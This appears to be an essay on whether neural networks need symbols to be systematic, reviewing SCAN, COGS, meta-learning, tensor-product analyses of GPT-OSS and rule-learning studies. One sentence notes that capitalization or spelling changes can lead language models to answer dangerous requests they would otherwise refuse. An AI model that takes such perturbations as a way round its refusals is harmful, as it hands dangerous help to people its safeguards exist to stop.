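*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes two main replies from critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some argued that the pair had underestimated how systematic specialized networks can be, and others that they had overestimated how systematic people are. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for exceptions, such as idioms and words like "good", which contributes something different to "good knife" and "good friend".

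Smolensky offered tensor products as a way for networks to have constituents without storing them as separate items. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these constituents cannot cause anything, because only the whole vector is really there. They also argued that a theory of the mind must explain why thought could hardly fail to be systematic, not just that a network can be. Constituent surgery weakens the first objection, because replacing one filler in GPT-OSS's vectors changes its answer in the expected way. It does not address the second, because the same network might not have been systematic with different training.

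### Levels of systematicity

"New combination" can mean several things. Vegner and colleagues use the three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

| Level | What the network can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | new combinations with every word in a familiar position | "Mary loves John", after "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John" |
| Quasi | the same inside embedded clauses, if similar sentences occurred in training | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
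| Strong | words in positions where they never occurred | "Mary loves John", after training with John only as a subject |

A test has to require the level of ability that researchers want to measure. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology, in which an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another pair of shapes that match each other. Researchers took success as evidence that animals understand the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals responded only to how varied a set of items was.

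A network's failure to generalise systematically can also mislead, because the network may have structured representations that it cannot use. Similarly, a young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but be too distracted to look for it.

### SCAN and COGS

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, the task with movement commands that Soulos and colleagues later analyzed. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for instance, means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on part of the commands and tested them on the rest:

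| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | over 99% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" by itself | 1.2% |

The networks knew what "jump" meant and had seen commands such as "look twice", but they could hardly ever carry out "jump twice".

The high score on random commands is evidence of weak systematicity at most. Vegner and colleagues point out that even with 98% of the commands held back, each test command without a conjunction appeared about eight times in the training data. The test with "jump" is meant to measure strong systematicity, but without recursion. Other researchers found that simple modelling tricks could produce good scores even on that test without structured representations.

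Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's COGS (2020) is closer to ordinary language. It trains networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then tests them on sentences that include familiar words in new positions, such as "hedgehog", which had appeared only as a subject in training. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training, but only 16–35% on the new kinds. They got almost none of the sentences right when clauses or phrases were nested more than two levels deep, the maximum in training.

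These were small networks trained from scratch on one task. The results showed that a network can learn a perfectly systematic language without becoming systematic itself, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

### Practice in recombining

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn. They first taught 25 people an artificial language from a few examples. One invented word might stand for a red circle, and another might mean that the previous item should appear three times. The participants interpreted new combinations of the words correctly 80.7% of the time.

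They then trained a standard transformer on a long series of such languages. For each one, it received a few examples and had to interpret new combinations. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network reached 82.4%, about the same as the participants, and made similar mistakes. GPT-4, without this training, reached 58% at best.

The method also worked on most of the older tests. Error rates were at most 0.22% on three SCAN tests, including the one with "jump", and 0.87% on the 18 kinds of COGS sentence that put familiar words in new positions. But the network failed every time on longer SCAN sequences and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures.

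A general-purpose network can therefore learn to recombine words without built-in symbols, which is evidence against the view that only a specially designed network could. But the training rewarded the same skill that the tests measured, and that skill did not extend to longer or more deeply nested examples. The result also doesn't meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that systematicity be guaranteed, since the transformer became systematic only with the right training.

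### New combinations in recent models

Large language models no longer fail at ordinary recombination in the way the early networks did. GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a moderately sized example. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues, it had to turn randomly generated sentences into the passive. A sentence with the same structure, followed by its passive, would be:

- The singer who the tall lawyer praised ignored the pilot behind the old baker.
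- The pilot behind the old baker was ignored by the singer who the tall lawyer praised.

The model has to move two whole phrases, whatever words they contain, and leave the verb "praised" unchanged. Most of these sentences were probably new to it. It got 94% of them right, and over 96% of the problems in arithmetic, code execution, changing tense and forming questions. The syllogisms were the only problems it often got wrong.

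Griffiths and colleagues report more evidence of this kind. Even in text written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. Later models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, though they sometimes attach properties to the wrong objects. Language models also remain sensitive to details that should not matter. For example, changes in capitalization or spelling can lead them to answer dangerous requests that they would otherwise refuse. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever.

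These successes establish weak systematicity and make quasi-systematicity plausible. Strong systematicity is harder to test because words like "singer" and "pilot" have been both subjects and objects in the training text. Results from 2026 are mixed in experiments where researchers control the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on invented facts. It could not use an unpractised fact as its second step, but a version that ran the same layers twice could.

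The evidence on depth is also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through three nested arithmetic operations without writing the steps down, which is deeper than many COGS training sentences but still shallow. Griffiths and colleagues note that many standard networks have trouble with inputs longer than those in training. Under condition 5, this counts against a network mainly if the trouble begins exactly at the greatest depth of nesting in its training examples, and outsiders rarely know that depth for a commercial model.

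A network without built-in symbols can therefore generalise systematically to new combinations in familiar structures. Whether it also generalises to new positions and greater depth depends on its architecture and training.

### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

It may seem odd that networks trained on COGS failed so often if networks generally store fillers and roles in a uniform way. The explanation that McCoy and colleagues suggest, that training may create such vectors only for the combinations it includes, is easier to follow with numbers. Their example of "queen" comes from word2vec, a lookup table of word vectors from 2013. With invented numbers, its entries might be:

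```
man   = (1, 0)       king  = (4, 0)
woman = (1, 2)       queen = (4, 2)

king − man + woman = (4, 2) = queen
```

These vectors are compositional, with one coordinate for royalty and the other for gender. Suppose that "queen" never occurs in the training text, so its vector stays at its random starting point, say (−1, 0.5). A researcher could still work out from the other three vectors that "queen" should be at (4, 2), but the model only looks up the entry for "queen" and gets (−1, 0.5). The addition describes the vectors that training produced, and the model doesn't calculate it.

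Other researchers have questioned how well such sums work in the real word2vec, but the illustration only requires that they could work. A transformer is more than a lookup table. It computes its later vectors by applying the same weights to every word, so it may do better on unseen combinations. Whether the illustration carries over to transformers is still open.

Vegner and colleagues distinguish representational systematicity, which concerns a network's vectors, from behavioural systematicity, which concerns its output. They say a network can also have the first without the second when one part has systematic representations but a later, unsystematic part determines the output. The transformer trained on invented facts is an example, because its lower layers found the right intermediate entity but its upper layers often lacked the second fact.

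The reverse case would be more important for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. If a network passed a test that really required strong systematicity, and a thorough analysis found no structured representations, premise 2 would be false. Vegner and colleagues think this would be a major theoretical breakthrough. But a failed search alone can't show that such representations are absent, because they might be in a form the search could not detect.

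### Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

Suppose a network is systematic. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, it must then implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues contrast this view with two others:

| Position | Role of symbols in the network | Expected finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | at best a rough description of its behaviour | no symbolic structure that the output depends on |
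| Implementationalism | the network carries out a symbol system exactly | symbolic structure without relevant deviations |
| Limitivism | the network comes close to a symbol system | symbolic structure with deviations that matter |

Eliminativism goes back to the network researchers of the 1980s. In 1988, Smolensky proposed limitivism, the view that a network approaches a symbol system in some limit but never reaches it. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit concerns the amount of training, the size of the network, numerical precision or noise.

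The edits to GPT-OSS count against eliminativism, at least for how the model stores its input. McCoy and colleagues also use them against implementationalism, because the average success rate was 0.903 and a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. This second argument is less convincing, because some edits would also fail if GPT-OSS had exact symbols with slightly different roles from those in the formula.

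An exact implementation can also tolerate deviations. The voltages in a computer chip vary slightly, but the circuits treat everything near the upper level as 1 and everything near the lower level as 0, so the variation doesn't affect the result. To decide between implementationalism and limitivism, we therefore need to know whether a network's deviations from the formula affect what it does next.

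### A decoder that prefers the idealized vectors

The most direct evidence for limitivism comes from the decoder that reconstructs complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors for the period at the end. McCoy and colleagues also gave it vectors from the fitted tensor product formula, which it had never seen in training. For the middle layer, the results were:

| Vectors given to the decoder | Sentences reconstructed exactly |
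|---|---|
| GPT-OSS's own | 0.71 |
| Calculated from the formula | 0.96 |

The difference is about 1,250 of the 5,000 test sentences. One would expect the opposite, since the decoder was trained on GPT-OSS's own vectors and the formula only approximates them.

McCoy and colleagues explain this result by proposing that GPT-OSS's vectors have an imprecise symbolic structure. The decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes mistakes where it is unclear. The formula reproduces the structure without the imprecision, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes. If this explanation is right, the ideal structure must be present in the original vectors in some sense, or the decoder could not have learned to use it.

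There are at least three other ways to read the gap, and they can all be true at once.

**Missing words.** The researchers calculate the formula's vectors from the sentence itself, so the formula includes every word and its position. GPT-OSS has to bring this information to the period through its attention heads, and some of it may never arrive. In that case, the formula supplies words that the model's vector lacks. A model that stored perfectly discrete symbols but sometimes dropped one would also produce a gap.

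GPT-OSS uses the vector at a period to predict the next word, so the vector probably also contains information such as the topic and the likely continuation. The formula has no terms for this information. It fits the average vector for each combination of words and positions, and averaging removes whatever else varies. The decoder may decode the formula's vector more easily simply because the other information is missing. That information acts as noise for the decoder, but it could be useful to GPT-OSS, and it could even be symbolic.

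The gap may exist because the decoder was limited. The decoder was trained on 200,000 sentences and first compressed GPT-OSS's 2,880-number vectors to 1,024 numbers. A better decoder might do well on the original vectors too. Training decoders on more sentences would show whether the gap shrinks.

An implementationalist can accept all three of these readings, but none of them supports eliminativism very well, because the decoder can use the formula's vectors only if they resemble something in GPT-OSS's own vectors.

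The comparison also involves a decoder that is not part of GPT-OSS. If imprecise symbols caused errors in GPT-OSS itself, replacing its vectors with idealized ones should improve its answers. McCoy and colleagues made this replacement in the six tasks, and accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal. GPT-OSS makes many mistakes on syllogisms, so its accuracy there had plenty of room to improve. Those mistakes probably come mainly from how it processes the premises, not from how precisely it stores them, although the idealized vectors could also have corrected some errors and introduced others.

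### Symbols in the problem and in the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues approach the three positions differently, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. A grammar may be the best description of the problem speakers face, but this does not mean that their brains contain the grammar. Networks might then provide the better account of the procedure.

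Griffiths and colleagues' argument concerns theories of the human mind. Psychologists inferred symbolic processes in people from their ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Networks now show similar abilities by the same standards, so these abilities are no longer evidence specifically for symbolic processes. Griffiths and colleagues add that most of these networks learned from sentences, programs and other data produced by symbolic systems.

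This weakens premise 2 of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but doesn't refute it. Networks could behave systematically without symbols, or they could contain symbols that produce the systematic behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues recognize both possibilities and call for more research into mechanisms. They expect the truth to lie between pure implementation and the elimination of symbols. The 2026 experiments are one attempt to find out, and McCoy co-wrote both papers.

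The linguist Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that networks succeed with language because they can work both symbolically and with distributed representations. Language is partly regular and partly fuzzy. For example, English normally requires a singular verb after a singular subject, yet "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are". Units in a network can handle both cases because many of their activation functions change gradually in the middle of their range but act almost like a switch at the ends.

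She counts processing as near-symbolic if a small part of a network has a causal role in handling a single linguistic construct. In one of her examples, researchers changed the activation of a single neuron in an older translation model. The Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados", and all three words still agreed. Both are correct, but the second refers to political parties. In another study, one circuit in the language model Gemma 2B handled subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

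Agreement is relevant to condition 3 because it restricts which words can go together. A circuit that works across two languages is also unlikely to depend on the spelling of particular words. However, being confined to a small part of the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for being symbolic, because a tensor product can spread every symbol over the whole vector, and a neuron for the past tense may take part in no general rule. Boleda acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy and accepts a reviewer's point that nobody has shown how such local mechanisms scale up to general rules.

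### Learning logical rules from examples

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared language models with people and with a symbolic model of thought. In their task, an invented word such as "wudsy" applies to coloured shapes that fit a rule. The learner sees one small set of objects at a time, guesses which are wudsy, and then receives the correct answers. Some of the 112 rules used only "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". Others also required quantifiers such as "all" and "some", as in "same colour as another object in the set".

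Over the last quarter of the objects, the shares of correct answers were:

| Learner | Rules without quantifiers | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.969 | 0.784 |
| People | 0.932 | 0.792 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show what current models can do. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, the stated rule matched its answers about 96% of the time. For rules without quantifiers, GPT-4 ended with a correct rule in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the symbolic model. For rules with quantifiers, GPT-4 never found a correct rule. Instead of "same colour as another object", it proposed "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))".

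In terms of types, "blue" is a function from objects to truth values. "And" can combine two such results, but a quantifier takes a whole function as its argument:

```
blue : Object → Bool
some : (Object → Bool) → Bool
```

GPT-4's stated rules therefore did not include functions that take other functions as arguments, though it may still have been able to represent them. People also found rules with such functions harder, and Loo and colleagues suggest that both people and GPT-4 may not have expected them in this task.

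Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma on some of the human answers. On new lists of objects, it predicted human answers better than the symbolic model did, accounting for 84.8% of their variation. Training it on the correct answers instead made it more accurate but much less like people, accounting for only 57.6% of the variation in their answers. Training on human answers also improved its predictions for 20 rules left out of the training, which combined familiar logical elements in new ways. It hardly improved predictions for rules about the colour of the majority, for which the training had included no relevant element. Both results are what one would expect if the model has reusable parts.

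Loo and colleagues conclude that the language model probably doesn't merely implement the symbolic model, because it produces different rules and predicts people's behaviour better. But they tested only one kind of symbolic model, and a system with other basic concepts, or another way of choosing between rules, would still be symbolic. They acknowledge that their results can't distinguish between these possibilities, and suggest that some language models may have logical concepts, which is one criterion for having a language of thought.

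Defenders of the language of thought also rely on evidence that language models do not directly challenge. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2023 that several properties of a language of thought, including separate constituents, roles independent of their fillers, and logical operators, occur together in human perception, in infants and in animals. Infants and animals do not acquire these properties by reading, but a language model might acquire them from text written by people who already think in symbols, which would leave the origin of the properties unexplained.

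Differences in learning speed support this reply. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 to 100 million words, and that language models trained on so little text are much less capable. A child may therefore start with something a language model has to learn from data. But the reply is about how human minds work and where their symbols come from. A network could still acquire an internal language through training, even if a child acquires one more quickly.

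### Systematic without types

Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic networks must contain symbols, these symbols would not have to be typed. Under their principle, whoever can process aRb can also process bRa, where a and b are objects and R is a relation. The notation already separates objects from relations, and the principle covers only the exchange of one object for another. It does not cover "loves John Mary", so a network that processed this as readily as "Mary loves John" would still be systematic.

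The behavioural tests share this limitation, because all their test sentences are well formed. The SCAN test with "jump" comes closest to testing types. A network that learns "jump" from a single command and then uses it correctly in "jump twice" must treat it like "walk" and "run", so the network has in effect assigned the word to a category. But SCAN never presents ill-formed commands such as "twice jump and", so the tests can't show whether that category rules out any combinations of words.

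Researchers could add such cases to a meta-learning experiment like the one from 2023. Each artificial language would include words for objects and words for operations, and the network would have to reject combinations in which an operation receives the wrong kind of argument. If the network learned a new word from one correct example and rejected it in the wrong position, it would have used a category inferred from how the word combines. This behaviour would be evidence for condition 3 as well as for systematicity. The researchers would still need to look inside the network to find out whether it derives the category of a whole expression from the categories of its parts.
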